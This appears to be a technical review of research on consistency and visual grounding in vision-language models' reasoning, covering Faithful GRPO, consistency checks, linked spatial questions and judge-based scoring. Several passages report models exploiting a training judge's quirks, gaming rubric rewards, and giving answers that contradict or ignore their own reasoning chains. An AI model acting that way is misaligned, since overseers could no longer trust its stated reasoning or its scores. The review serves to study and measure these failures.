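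Training makes the second chain more likely, including its false conclusion, and makes the fourth chain less likely even though its conclusion is true. Over many groups, chains that usually lead to right answers still become more likely. But if the model can answer correctly without following its chain, the reward gives it no incentive to keep the chain and the answer consistent.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B can apparently answer well without reasoning first. Before any training, it averaged 64.2% on Kancheti and colleagues' benchmarks when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. A model like this can easily gain accuracy by writing a chain of reasoning and then ignoring it when it answers.

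Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, also attribute inconsistency to GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Reasoning chains are much longer than answers, so Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty mostly restricts the chain. When they removed it from answer-only training on videos of everyday tasks, the share of consistent responses rose from 57.9% to 70.0%.

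### Accuracy up, coherence down

Kancheti and colleagues first trained their model to imitate about 45,000 reasoning chains generated with the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They then ran GRPO on about 49,000 questions, with five responses to each. They tested the model on seven spatial benchmarks with about 6,300 questions in total.

Over 1,000 steps of answer-only training, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The paper's abstract gives 24.5% for the final inconsistency rate, but the body gives 26.1% throughout, so this report uses 26.1%. The final accuracy is only about one point higher than the untrained model achieved by answering directly.

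Two models from other developers, TreeVGR and ViGoRL-Spatial, were also inconsistent, on 26.0% and 16.2% of responses respectively. Both were trained to tie their reasoning to places in the image.

The answer-only model was inconsistent most often on MindCube, in 57.1% of its responses. Wang, Yin and colleagues built this benchmark from 976 groups of images, each showing one scene from several views (*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, 2025). In some groups, the camera turns on the spot, as in the armchair room. In others, it moves around a central object, and each view shows that object in front of a different neighbor. The model has to work out that something behind the object in one view would be to its side in another. GPT-5 got 93% right on the first kind of group but only 34% on the second, where chance is 32%.

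The answer-only model got 41.7% of the MindCube questions right. Even if all of these correct answers contradicted their chains, at least 15% of its responses must have been inconsistent and wrong. So correct answers that contradict faulty chains can't explain all of the inconsistency. Only 37.3% of the checkable visual claims in the chains were accurate.

### Thresholds instead of bonuses

Kancheti and colleagues' remedy, Faithful GRPO, uses three extra scores:

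- **Consistency** is 1 if the answer follows from the chain and 0 if it doesn't, according to a judge that sees only text.
- **Semantic grounding** is the share of the chain's visual claims that a judge with access to the image finds accurate.
- **Spatial grounding** measures how well the boxes that the model draws around objects match the known boxes, for training questions that have them.

The obvious approach is to add these scores to the reward, but then a model can trade one for another. Faithful GRPO instead sets a minimum for each average score: 0.95 for consistency and semantic grounding, and 0.7 for spatial grounding. Training maximizes the original reward subject to these minimums. Each minimum has a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda_k$, which changes after every batch:

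$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \text{clip}\bigl(\lambda_k + \eta\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{c}_k$ is the batch's average score and $\tau_k$ is the minimum. The weights start at 1 and can't exceed 5, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.05. If 75% of the relevant responses are consistent, the consistency weight rises by 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.01. If all of them are consistent, it falls by only 0.0025, so the weight can rise much faster than it falls.

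The method also normalizes each score separately within the group before combining them:

$$\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}_{i,\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k\, \hat{A}_{i,k}$$

If the scores were summed before normalization, the one that varied most within the group would dominate. Normalizing each score separately therefore helps when a score varies only a little. Kancheti and colleagues also write that it helps when every response in a group has the same consistency score, but it can't, because subtracting the group's mean leaves zero either way.

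These are the results for the 7B model:

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and spatial grounding added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| The same two scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Faithful GRPO, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.54% |
| Faithful GRPO, all three scores, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO, all three scores, changing weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

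The fixed weights did nearly as well as the changing ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from separate normalization. The full method also raised semantic grounding from 72.7% to 86.0% on average, and from 37.3% to 60.1% on MindCube.

The fall in inconsistency is far too large to be noise, but the accuracy gain is less certain. Some of the benchmarks are small, so each average has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, and the order of the three Faithful GRPO versions could be due to chance. More than half of the two-point gain over answer-only training comes from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. It fell slightly on two of the other benchmarks. Perhaps coherence helps most where the answer depends on several steps of reasoning, but one benchmark isn't enough to show that.

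### Why wrong answers earn no consistency reward

Faithful GRPO counts the consistency score only when the answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could meet the minimum by giving wrong answers that follow from wrong chains, which is easier than solving the problem.

The table shows how this works for the four responses about the stool. It adds a consistency score with a weight of 1, first for all answers and then only for correct ones. The last column applies the rule in one simple way, by comparing consistency scores only between the two correct responses.

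| Chain concludes | Answer | Answer only | Consistency for all answers | Consistency for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Behind (right) | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Front | Behind (right) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Front | Front (wrong) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Behind | Front (wrong) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

If consistency counts for all answers, the coherent wrong response scores the same as the incoherent right one. At the maximum consistency weight of 5, the wrong response would score +4 and the right one −4. If consistency counts only for right answers, the wrong response gains nothing from its coherence.

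A related experiment suggests that this danger is real. In *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to give matching answers to a question and an altered version of it. Mirroring the image, for example, should change "left" to "right". Their method, SAGE, compares only the answers, not the reasoning chains, but it has the same problem, since both answers can be wrong in matching ways.

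SAGE pays its bonus only if at least one answer is right, which means that both must be right if they match. The researchers also tried paying for any match:

| Training | Matching pairs | Both right | Both wrong but matching | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 24.1% | 37.3% | 43.8 |
| SAGE | 75.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 52.9 |
| Bonus for any match | 81.1% | 38.4% | 42.7% | 49.4 |

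Giving the bonus for any match produced the most consistent model, but more of its matching pairs were wrong than right. This version also used a fixed set of altered questions, while SAGE's set changed during training, so the bonus rule may not explain the whole difference. Even with SAGE, which withholds the bonus from consistent errors, 30.2% of pairs were wrong but matching.

### The judges and the missing check

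During training, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct judged both consistency and semantic grounding. GPT-5.4 judged them in the final tests, so the trained model could not raise its test results just by exploiting the Qwen judge's quirks.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends a similar comparison. It grades the same responses throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge can't cause that pattern. Since GPT-5.4 also rated almost all of Faithful GRPO's responses consistent, it is unlikely that the model got this result by exploiting only the Qwen judge.

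Changing the judge doesn't help if the criterion is faulty, though. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its starting version when strong judges used the training criteria, but lost when similar judges compared overall quality without them. The criteria rewarded completeness and barely covered errors or padding.

Kancheti and colleagues' consistency prompt instructs the judge to ignore "visual, spatial, numeric, or coordinate-based information", even though the conclusion in these benchmarks is often a direction or a number. It also instructs the judge to mark vague reasoning as "uncertain" but allows only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. Some of the 26.1% may therefore be unclear chains rather than contradictions.

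A more serious gap is that the prompt doesn't require an argument. In one of the paper's sample responses, where the trained model has to count giraffes, the chain first mentions several giraffes, then repeats the number three in every later sentence, and the answer is three. A counting question may not need much more reasoning than that, but another chain, about whether a pillow or a lamp is closer, is just as repetitive. Its first sentence describes where the two objects are, and the other three all state that the pillow is closer. These chains are coherent and, according to the paper, true of the images, but they mostly repeat their conclusions. The semantic grounding prompt tells its judge not to penalize repetition either.

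The paper also lacks evidence that GPT-5.4's consistency labels match human ones. According to the paper, the appendix compares the judge with human annotations, but it actually compares two models' judgments of whether final answers match the answer key. Their kappa of 0.997 supports the accuracy figures but not the inconsistency rates. In the Apple study, the judge rejected about 10% of the responses that people found consistent. An inconsistency rate of 0.54% therefore suggests that GPT-5.4 is more lenient, or that the trained model states its conclusions so plainly that a judge has little to interpret.

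### What the score can measure after training

Faithful GRPO never rewarded consistency in wrong answers, yet wrong answers became consistent too. The final model got about 32.8% of its answers wrong, and only 1.7% of all its responses were inconsistent. Even if every inconsistent response was wrong, about 95% of the wrong answers were consistent.

A consistency check on this model would therefore be nearly useless for finding errors. An answer has a 67.2% chance of being right before the check, and passing would raise that only to 68.3% even if every inconsistent response were wrong. The rule about correct answers protects the model's accuracy during training, but it doesn't preserve the check's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

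Cao and colleagues report the numbers needed to calculate the change directly. Their method, CORA, rewards consistency whether or not the answer is correct. They sorted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses by correctness and consistency, after answer-only training and after CORA. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is 1 when a pass carries no information.

| Benchmark | Training | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Likelihood ratio |
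|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | Answer only | 86% | 34% | 2.55 |
| MathVision | CORA | 94% | 64% | 1.46 |
| PuzzleVQA | Answer only | 83% | 85% | 0.97 |
| PuzzleVQA | CORA | 96% | 96% | 1.00 |

On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, consistent wrong answers made up 30.2% of all responses after answer-only training and 53.8% after CORA. The model was also more accurate after CORA, but the share of consistent answers that were right barely changed, from 23% to 22%. Part of the rise in consistent wrong answers may come from responses that previously reached no clear conclusion. Inconsistency rates reported elsewhere in the paper for the same two models on MathVision are much lower, probably because they exclude such responses.

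On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, the check was already uninformative after answer-only training. Wrong answers passed slightly more often than correct ones. This resembles the Apple study, where answers that failed the check were sometimes more likely to be correct.

The model with the lowest inconsistency rate is not always the most accurate. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of their small trained classifier to provide the reward, and tested the result on CV-Bench, a set of visual perception questions. Inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3%, below the 77.8% from answer-only training. Wrong answers that matched their reasoning became more common. In Chen and colleagues' video experiments, the method with the highest consistency, 86.4%, scored 49.4% on the hardest test, while their preferred method had 82.4% consistency and scored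 53.4%.

Coherence can still be worth training for, because it lets a reader see which claims the answer depends on. But if a high consistency score results from training for consistency, it isn't independent evidence that the reasoning is reliable.

### Rewarding the steps instead

Another option is to reward something other than consistency and keep consistency as a test. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B write eight reasoning chains for each training question and kept those that led to the right answer. If more than three remained, a text-only model listed the steps they shared. This produced a short checklist, or rubric, for 67% of the 38,870 questions. During training, part of the reward depended on the answer and part on the share of the checklist that the chain satisfied.

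Jia and colleagues report ordinary accuracy and "strict accuracy", which counts an answer only if it is both correct and consistent with its chain. A model can't raise strict accuracy with coherent wrong answers. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer and a judge without a rubric | 53.1% | 49.4% |
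| Answer and a rubric | 55.3% | 53.2% |

With answer-only training, 6.7% of all responses were correct but inconsistent, compared with 2.0% for AutoRubric. During training, the inconsistency rate on MathVision stayed around 10% with rubrics but was above 20% and rising with answer-only training. Unlike Kancheti and colleagues, Jia and colleagues checked their consistency judge by hand, though on only 100 responses. The judge found more than 85% of the inconsistencies, and more than 90% of those it flagged were real.

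The reward and the test aren't fully separate, because a checklist can include the step that reaches the final result. A chain that satisfies such a checklist will usually agree with a correct answer. A checklist can also include mistakes that the chains share. If the model often made the two mistakes about the armchair that cancel out, both could end up on the checklist. The prompt includes a warning against wrong calculations, but the text-only model that writes the checklists can't see the photographs to check where the armchair is.

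## Agreement between separate answers: sub-questions and viewpoints

Consistency rewards and re-checks both compare an answer with the reasoning in the same response. Researchers can also ask a model several related questions and compare its answers with one another. This requires only a rule for how the correct answers relate, so no one has to judge a text.

In the armchair room, turning from the bookcase to the door swaps left and right. A model that puts the armchair on its right when facing the bookcase should therefore put it on its left when facing the door. If it misses the turn, it will answer "right" both times and break this rule. The mistake is then visible, whereas it was hidden in the "Missed turn" response because the answer agreed with its own chain. But if the model wrongly places the armchair in frame 1, it will answer "left" when facing the bookcase and "right" when facing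 the door, which satisfies the rule even though both answers are wrong.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't check directly, such as chess programs stronger than any human. Their rules have two parts. If some inputs satisfy a relation $P$, then the correct answers must satisfy a relation $Q$. A model is consistent if its own answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ always obey the same rule:

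$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

If the inputs satisfy $P$ but the answers break $Q$, at least one answer is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, one or both forecasts are wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

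Even very strong systems break such rules. Rotating or mirroring a chess position that has no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela Chess Zero's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions.

Agreement offers no matching proof that the answers are right. Suppose a model answers two versions of a four-option question and has a probability $p$ of being right each time, independently. When both answers are wrong, they match with probability $q$. The chance that two matching answers are right is then

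$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\,q}.$$

If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, $q$ is 1/3, and agreement raises the chance of being right to 57%. If $q$ is 87%, agreement lowers it to 34%. An answer from a contradictory pair would then be right 46% of the time, so a user would do better to trust that answer than one from a pair that agrees.

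The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested different models rather than asking one model twice. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so agreement between better models isn't necessarily more trustworthy.

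Agreement can still be useful evidence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared forecasting systems and found that some consistency scores were strongly correlated with accuracy. But how strongly agreement supports an answer depends on how often errors coincide, which differs between tasks.

### Breaking a question into parts

One way to check a VLM's direct answer is to compare it with an answer worked out from simpler sub-questions. In *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024) first had a VLM answer a question directly. Another VLM then split the question into simpler ones, which the first VLM answered. The first VLM and a separate text-only model then acted as reasoners, each using the sub-answers to answer the original question. A direct answer counted as reliable if it matched the reasoner's answer. In the version with both reasoners,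 a second round of sub-questions settled cases where they led to different verdicts on reliability.

Yang and colleagues tested three VLMs on six tasks. The best version of the method mislabeled 31.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, 30.5% of Idefics2-8B's and 26.8% of InternVL-1.5's, by trusting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. The best alternatives, which used the model's word probabilities or rephrased questions, mislabeled 34.3%, 35.6% and 27.6%. These gains are modest, and on some tasks the method was worse than no method. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, LLaVA got only 24.5% of the questions right, so rejecting every answer would have mislabeled 24.5% of them, while the versions of the method mislabeled 31% to 46%.

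The separate text model helped the weakest VLM most, while the strongest VLM did best when it reasoned over its own sub-answers. In one example, a VLM correctly identifies some birds as geese in a sub-answer but then returns to its original wrong answer. Given the same sub-answers, the text model reaches a different conclusion, which exposes the inconsistency.

*TRACE* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) also uses sub-questions, but has the model go through the whole set several times and measures how stable each step is. The set, called an auxiliary reasoning set, has to extract everything relevant from the image, because the model then answers the main question without seeing the image. Each sub-question lists the earlier ones it depends on, and each run through the set is called a path.

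For sub-question $i$ in path $j$, let $C_{i,j}$ be the share of all paths that gave the same answer. With $n$ sub-questions and $K$ paths, the two main scores are

$$PMC_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i,j}, \qquad GMC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} PMC_j.$$

Path mean consistency ($PMC$) measures how much one path agrees with the others, and global mean consistency ($GMC$) is the average over all paths for that question. The consistency gap for path $j$ is $PMC_j - GMC$.

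Here are five invented paths for the question about the stool. The correct answer to every sub-question is "right", and the stool is behind the table.

| Path | Side of the table the chair is on in frame 1 | Side the stool is on in frame 2 | Side the second camera stood on, seen from frame 1 | Final answer | $PMC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Right | Right | Right | Behind | 0.80 |
| C and D | Right | Right | Left | Front | 0.73 |
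| E | Right | Left | Right | Front | 0.60 |

A majority vote on the final answers would choose "front", which is wrong. But paths A and B, which are right, agree most with the other paths on the individual steps. The three wrong paths reach "front" through different mistakes, which a vote on final answers can't detect.

Imani and colleagues sort paths into regions, using a threshold $t$ that the user chooses:

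- **Reliable-Correct:** $GMC \ge t$ and $PMC_j \ge GMC$
- **Reliable-Incorrect:** $GMC < t$ and $PMC_j < GMC$
- **Uncertain:** all other paths

In the stool example, $GMC$ is 0.73. With $t$ at 0.7, paths A to D all count as "Reliable-Correct", although C and D are wrong.

In real paths, $PMC$ is clearly but not sharply related to correctness. In four comparisons across three models and two sets of science and mathematics questions, correct paths averaged a $PMC$ of 0.85 to 0.92, and wrong paths averaged 0.77 to 0.81. For GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro, Imani and colleagues report that about 73.7% of the paths in the "Reliable-Correct" region were correct and 80.5% of those in the "Reliable-Incorrect" region were wrong.

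These figures may be too favorable. Before filtering, GPT-4.1 was less accurate with the sub-questions (48.2%) than without them (54.3%), because the sub-questions sometimes missed information in the image. Imani and colleagues then removed sets whose accuracy fell below the baseline. That requires the answer key, so someone checking new answers couldn't do the same.

TRACE is also meant to locate mistakes by finding the first failure step, which is the earliest sub-question where a path with a wrong final answer differs from the majority. In the paper's geometry example, the task is to find angle A in a figure with a circle centered at O. Angle AOC is 130° in the failing path and 80° in the majority, and the paper marks 130° as the error.

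But the path seems to have been right at that step. The path and the majority both put angle COD at 50°. If A, O and D lie on one line, angle AOC is 180° − 50° = 130°. Since OA and OC are both radii, angle A is then (180° − 130°) / 2 = 25°, which is the correct final answer. The mistake apparently came later, when the path halved 130° to get 65°. If so, the method flagged a correct step as the error because most other paths had got that step wrong.

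### The same distance from several viewpoints

The distance between two objects doesn't depend on where the camera is. Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) used this fact in *Consistent Yet Wrong* to test whether stable answers reflect an understanding of the scene. Their test, ViewDiag, has 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of objects in 80 scenes, with 2 to 10 views of each pair. For each question, the model sees one view with the two objects marked and estimates the distance between them in meters.

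For accuracy, Bhat and Yamasaki use the mean absolute error, the average difference between the estimate $\hat{y}_i$ and the true distance $y_i$:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

For consistency, they measure how concentrated a model's answers are. If $p(y)$ is the share of all its answers that equal $y$, then

$$\text{top-1 mass} = \max_y p(y), \qquad \text{effective support} = \frac{1}{\sum_y p(y)^2}.$$

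Top-1 mass is the share of the model's answers that give its most common number. Effective support is roughly how many different numbers it uses regularly. A model that always answers "2 meters" would score 1 on both.

| Model | Mean error | Top-1 mass | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 3.9% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 12 |
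| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 29.7% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% | 3.2 |

ZoeDepth, which isn't a VLM, estimates the depth of each part of an image, and Bhat and Yamasaki calculated distances from its output. DepthLM is a VLM adapted to estimate depth. The other four are general-purpose VLMs, and each relied heavily on the same few numbers. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the same answer to 40% of the questions. A model with a default answer will look stable when the camera moves, even if it has inferred nothing about the scene.

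However, these scores don't directly measure stability across views, because they pool the answers for all the pairs. A perfect model would give one answer per pair, so its effective support could be no higher than 176. ZoeDepth scored 450, so its estimates for the same pair must vary between views, perhaps only by centimeters. A VLM that rounds its answers will also look more concentrated than a program that doesn't. The spread within each pair would have been a better measure of stability. Bhat and Yamasaki do plot some individual pairs for which a VLM's wrong estimate barely changes from view to view.

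ZoeDepth's lead comes from outdoor scenes. On the driving images, its mean error was 8.1 m, compared with 16.6 m for Qwen2-VL-7B. Removing those images from the totals leaves an indoor error of about 3.6 m for ZoeDepth, 3.5 m for Qwen2-VL-7B, 3.2 m for InternVL3-8B and 3.0 m for DepthLM. So indoors, the VLMs that often repeated a few numbers did about as well as the geometric method.

Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the internal activity of some models across pairs of views that produced the same answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the activity differed between the views, which they interpret as a sign that the model's decisions aren't based on the evidence. I don't find this convincing, because a model that understood the scene would also process the two images differently and correctly give the same distance.

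### Linked questions about perspective

The ViewDiag models are mostly small and old. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 994 questions about 72 real indoor scenes. In the active setting, a model starts with one photograph and can make up to 40 moves to collect more before it answers. It keeps only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones. On the "oracle route", it instead receives the photographs along the shortest path that shows all the evidence.

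Some of the questions form linked groups. One type of group asks for two distances and then which is greater. The other asks two perspective questions, and the second swaps the place where someone stands with the object they face. For example, if a lamp between a sofa and a desk is to the front-left of someone at the sofa facing the desk, it is to the front-right of someone at the desk facing the sofa.

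The commercial models contradicted themselves on at most 2.9% of the distance groups. The perspective pairs were much harder:

| Model | Contradictory pairs, exploring | Contradictory pairs, oracle route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.4% |

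Liu and colleagues report that Opus, Sol and Sonnet broke fewer than 2.5% of the rules on the oracle route. That figure includes the distance groups, where these three models made no contradictions. With only 53 perspective pairs, small differences between models mean little. Terra's rate while exploring is low partly because it declined to answer 39% of the answerable questions, and a pair counts only if the model answers both questions.

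While exploring, Qwen3.6-27B contradicted itself in 91.1% of its answer pairs, compared with the 75% expected from random answers. A model that gives the same direction from both places will contradict itself every time, so a rate above chance suggests that the model often fails to account for turning around.

Liu and colleagues found no contradictions in groups where every answer was correct, which must be true if the rules are valid. The share of mistakes the rules miss is more informative, and the published figures allow a rough estimate for Claude Opus. It got 72% of the perspective questions right while exploring. If the linked questions were about as hard as the rest, 28% of the answers in the pairs were wrong. Even if both answers were wrong in every contradictory pair, those pairs would account for only 15 of these 28 percentage points. In at least 13% of the pairs, then, both answers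 must have been wrong but consistent with each other, so the rule caught at most about half of the pairs that contained a mistake.

### Answers that conflict with the model's own map

A program can also work out answers from a model's description of a scene and compare them with the model's direct answers. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026) does this with CRISP, a benchmark of 9,839 questions about 1,162 single images of rooms and streets. Each model answers the questions directly. In a separate task, it lists the size of each marked object and its distance from the camera, and the distance and direction from one central object to each of the others. The program derives its answers from this list by fixed rules and gives partial credit when numerical answers are close.

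The 13 models had consistency scores between 34.2 and 57.3. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost equally accurate when they answered directly, at 47.9% and 47.7%, but their consistency scores were 39.0 and 50.0. Li and Yu conclude that LLaVA relies on verbal shortcuts, such as assuming that drawers are usually near wardrobes. Alternatively, LLaVA may be able to judge some relations from the image but be bad at writing them down as measurements.

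When the direct answer and the description conflict, which one to trust depends on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers derived from the description scored 55.0%, higher than its direct answers. Using derived answers raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.8% to 58.8%. LLaVA's derived answers scored 42.0%, lower than its direct ones.

A mismatch in CRISP is also weaker evidence of an error than a mismatch between two linked answers, because some correct answers will look inconsistent. The program counts a failure when the description leaves out a relation it needs or when the derived answer matches none of the options. Even with perfectly accurate descriptions, it fails on about 5% of the questions, all of which require imagining a new object or viewpoint.

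Li and Yu also measured how often the two answers agreed but were both wrong, which they call "consistent hallucination". This happened in 12.2% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both of Gemini's answers were wrong in 42% of cases, so when both were wrong, they agreed about 9% of the time, compared with 87% in the Colombian law test. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an answer and a list of measurements may be less likely to share a mistake than two answers to a multiple-choice question. If so, agreement between an answer and a list of measurements is stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

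### Compared with re-reading one response

An "Inconsistent" label in self-consistency prompting also indicates a contradiction, but between an answer and its reasoning chain. Even if the label is right, the answer may be correct and the mistake may be in the chain. The label also depends on a model's judgment, which can be lenient or biased toward familiar text, while a program that compares "front-left" with "front-right" has neither problem.

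Agreement over repeated runs may be more informative too. Before filtering, GPT-4.1's accuracy with sub-questions was 41% to 53%, depending on the settings. Relative to those accuracies, the "Reliable-Correct" region has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 4, compared with 1.5 to 2.0 for a "Consistent" label from the Qwen models. The "Reliable-Incorrect" region has a ratio of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.36 to 0.52 for "Inconsistent". However, the models and tasks differed, TRACE sets aside its uncertain cases, and the filtering changes the starting accuracy.

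The two approaches also catch different mistakes. A linked question can expose the missed turn in the armchair room, which a re-check would probably not catch. But if a model's reasoning concludes "right" and it then answers "left", a re-check can catch the mismatch. A linked question won't if the model's other answer also fits "left".

Extra questions take more computing time. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues' method with two reasoners took 6.9 seconds per question, compared with 0.22 seconds for a direct answer. Writing the sub-questions took most of the 6.9 seconds. Mirrored questions for ReMindView-Bench would take less computing time, because a script could write each pair from a template.

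## Whether the reasoning is true of the images

Re-checks and linked questions compare a model's outputs with one another. To tell whether a reasoning chain is grounded, a judge has to compare the chain's statements with the scene. Xue and colleagues could do this on a large scale because Blender stores the position of everything in their rooms.

### Scoring each phase against the room

Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as outside judges. They gave each judge the chain and facts about which objects are visible in each frame, where the cameras stand relative to one another, and in which of eight directions each object lies from each viewpoint. For each phase of the reasoning, the judge calculated the percentage of stated spatial relations that matched the facts. The judges were instructed to ignore the final answer and the fluency of the writing, and their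 three scores were averaged.

| Model | Final answer | Frame description | Frame alignment | Query reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Correct | 73.2% | 43.8% | 32.6% |
| 3B | Wrong | 68.7% | 31.4% | 18.5% |
| 7B | Correct | 76.1% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| 7B | Wrong | 72.5% | 43.6% | 21.9% |
| 32B | Correct | 81.9% | 63.5% | 38.8% |
| 32B | Wrong | 76.8% | 44.2% | 24.6% |

Most statements about single frames were true, but most statements in the last phase were false, even when the answer was right. The 3B model gave a true relation 18.5% of the time, which is not far above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight directions at random.

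Frame descriptions were only 4 to 5 points more accurate when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In the later phases, the gap was 12 to 19 points. This fits Xue and colleagues' claim that VLMs perform well within a frame and much worse across frames.

However, some errors in the later phases may come from earlier ones. In the stool example, the model needed the chair's position in both frames to work out where the second camera stood. If every alignment depends on two such descriptions, and mistakes are independent, the 7B model would have both right about 58% of the time for its correct answers (0.761 squared), which is almost exactly its alignment score. For the 32B model's wrong answers, the same calculation gives 59%, well above the actual alignment score of 44.2%, so those chains probably contain new mistakes about how the views fit together.

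The judges skip any object that doesn't match the list of visible ones, so inventing an object doesn't lower a model's score. The alignment scores are also puzzling. In view-centric sets, a model can get alignment right by copying the camera's turns from the prompt. If 40% of the judged responses were view-centric and copied the turns correctly, the alignment score should be at least about 40%, but the 3B model's wrong answers scored 31.4%. Perhaps the sample contained few view-centric responses, the model miscopied the turns, or the judges marked correctly copied turns as wrong. Xue and colleagues don't report the mix of responses or any human check of the judges.

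### Consistent chains with false steps

The 32B model labeled 83.6% of its correct answers "Consistent", but only 38.8% of the relations in the last phase of their chains were true. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts responses and the second counts relations. A chain with one true relation and two false ones can still be labeled "Consistent".

If the figures come from the same responses and the 38.8% is an average over responses, at most 38.8% of the chains had no false relations in the last phase, because a larger share would have raised the average. Even if all of those chains passed the check, at least 44.8% of the correct answers (83.6 − 38.8) passed with a false relation in the last phase. The minimum is 37.8% for the 7B model and 32.2% for the 3B model.

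The minimum rose with model size because the pass rate for correct answers went up by 18.8 points from 3B to 32B, while the share of true relations in the last phase went up by only 6.2 points.

A "Consistent" label is poor evidence that a chain is true, but a false relation in the chain may not affect the answer. For example, a chain about the stool could give the wrong corner for a plant, yet its steps from the chair to the stool could still be correct.

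When the model re-checks its response, it could use the images to catch false statements, but it may not. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a model reads the color of a cap correctly from a photograph. When the researchers insert a false statement about the color at the start of its reasoning, it follows the statement and answers "red". When it gets the same false statement but the evidence is text instead of an image, it correctly answers "black". Replacing the image with text also made other models much better at recovering from false statements. The effect may be weaker in a re-check, where the model reads the reasoning as input instead of continuing it.

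### Right choices with invalid explanations

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) graded explanations as well as answers. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views of an indoor scene. For one view, the researchers edited the scene by moving, turning, swapping, deleting or altering objects, or by mirroring the room. The model has to choose the view that doesn't fit the other three and explain its choice.

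In one example, views B and D show a basketball, and views A and C don't. View A includes the place where the ball should be, so A is the odd one out. View C doesn't show that place, so we can't tell from it whether the ball is there.

People chose the right view 83.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, scored 39.7%. The other five scored below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they chose misleading views like C.

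A right choice counted as a "True solve" only if the explanation gave real and sufficient visual evidence. Under this rule, Astra Pro's score fell from 39.7% to 34.9%. Across the six models, 404 of the 1,368 right choices (29.5%) lacked a valid explanation. The human participants didn't have to explain their choices, so the fair comparison is between their 83.3% and Astra Pro's 39.7%.

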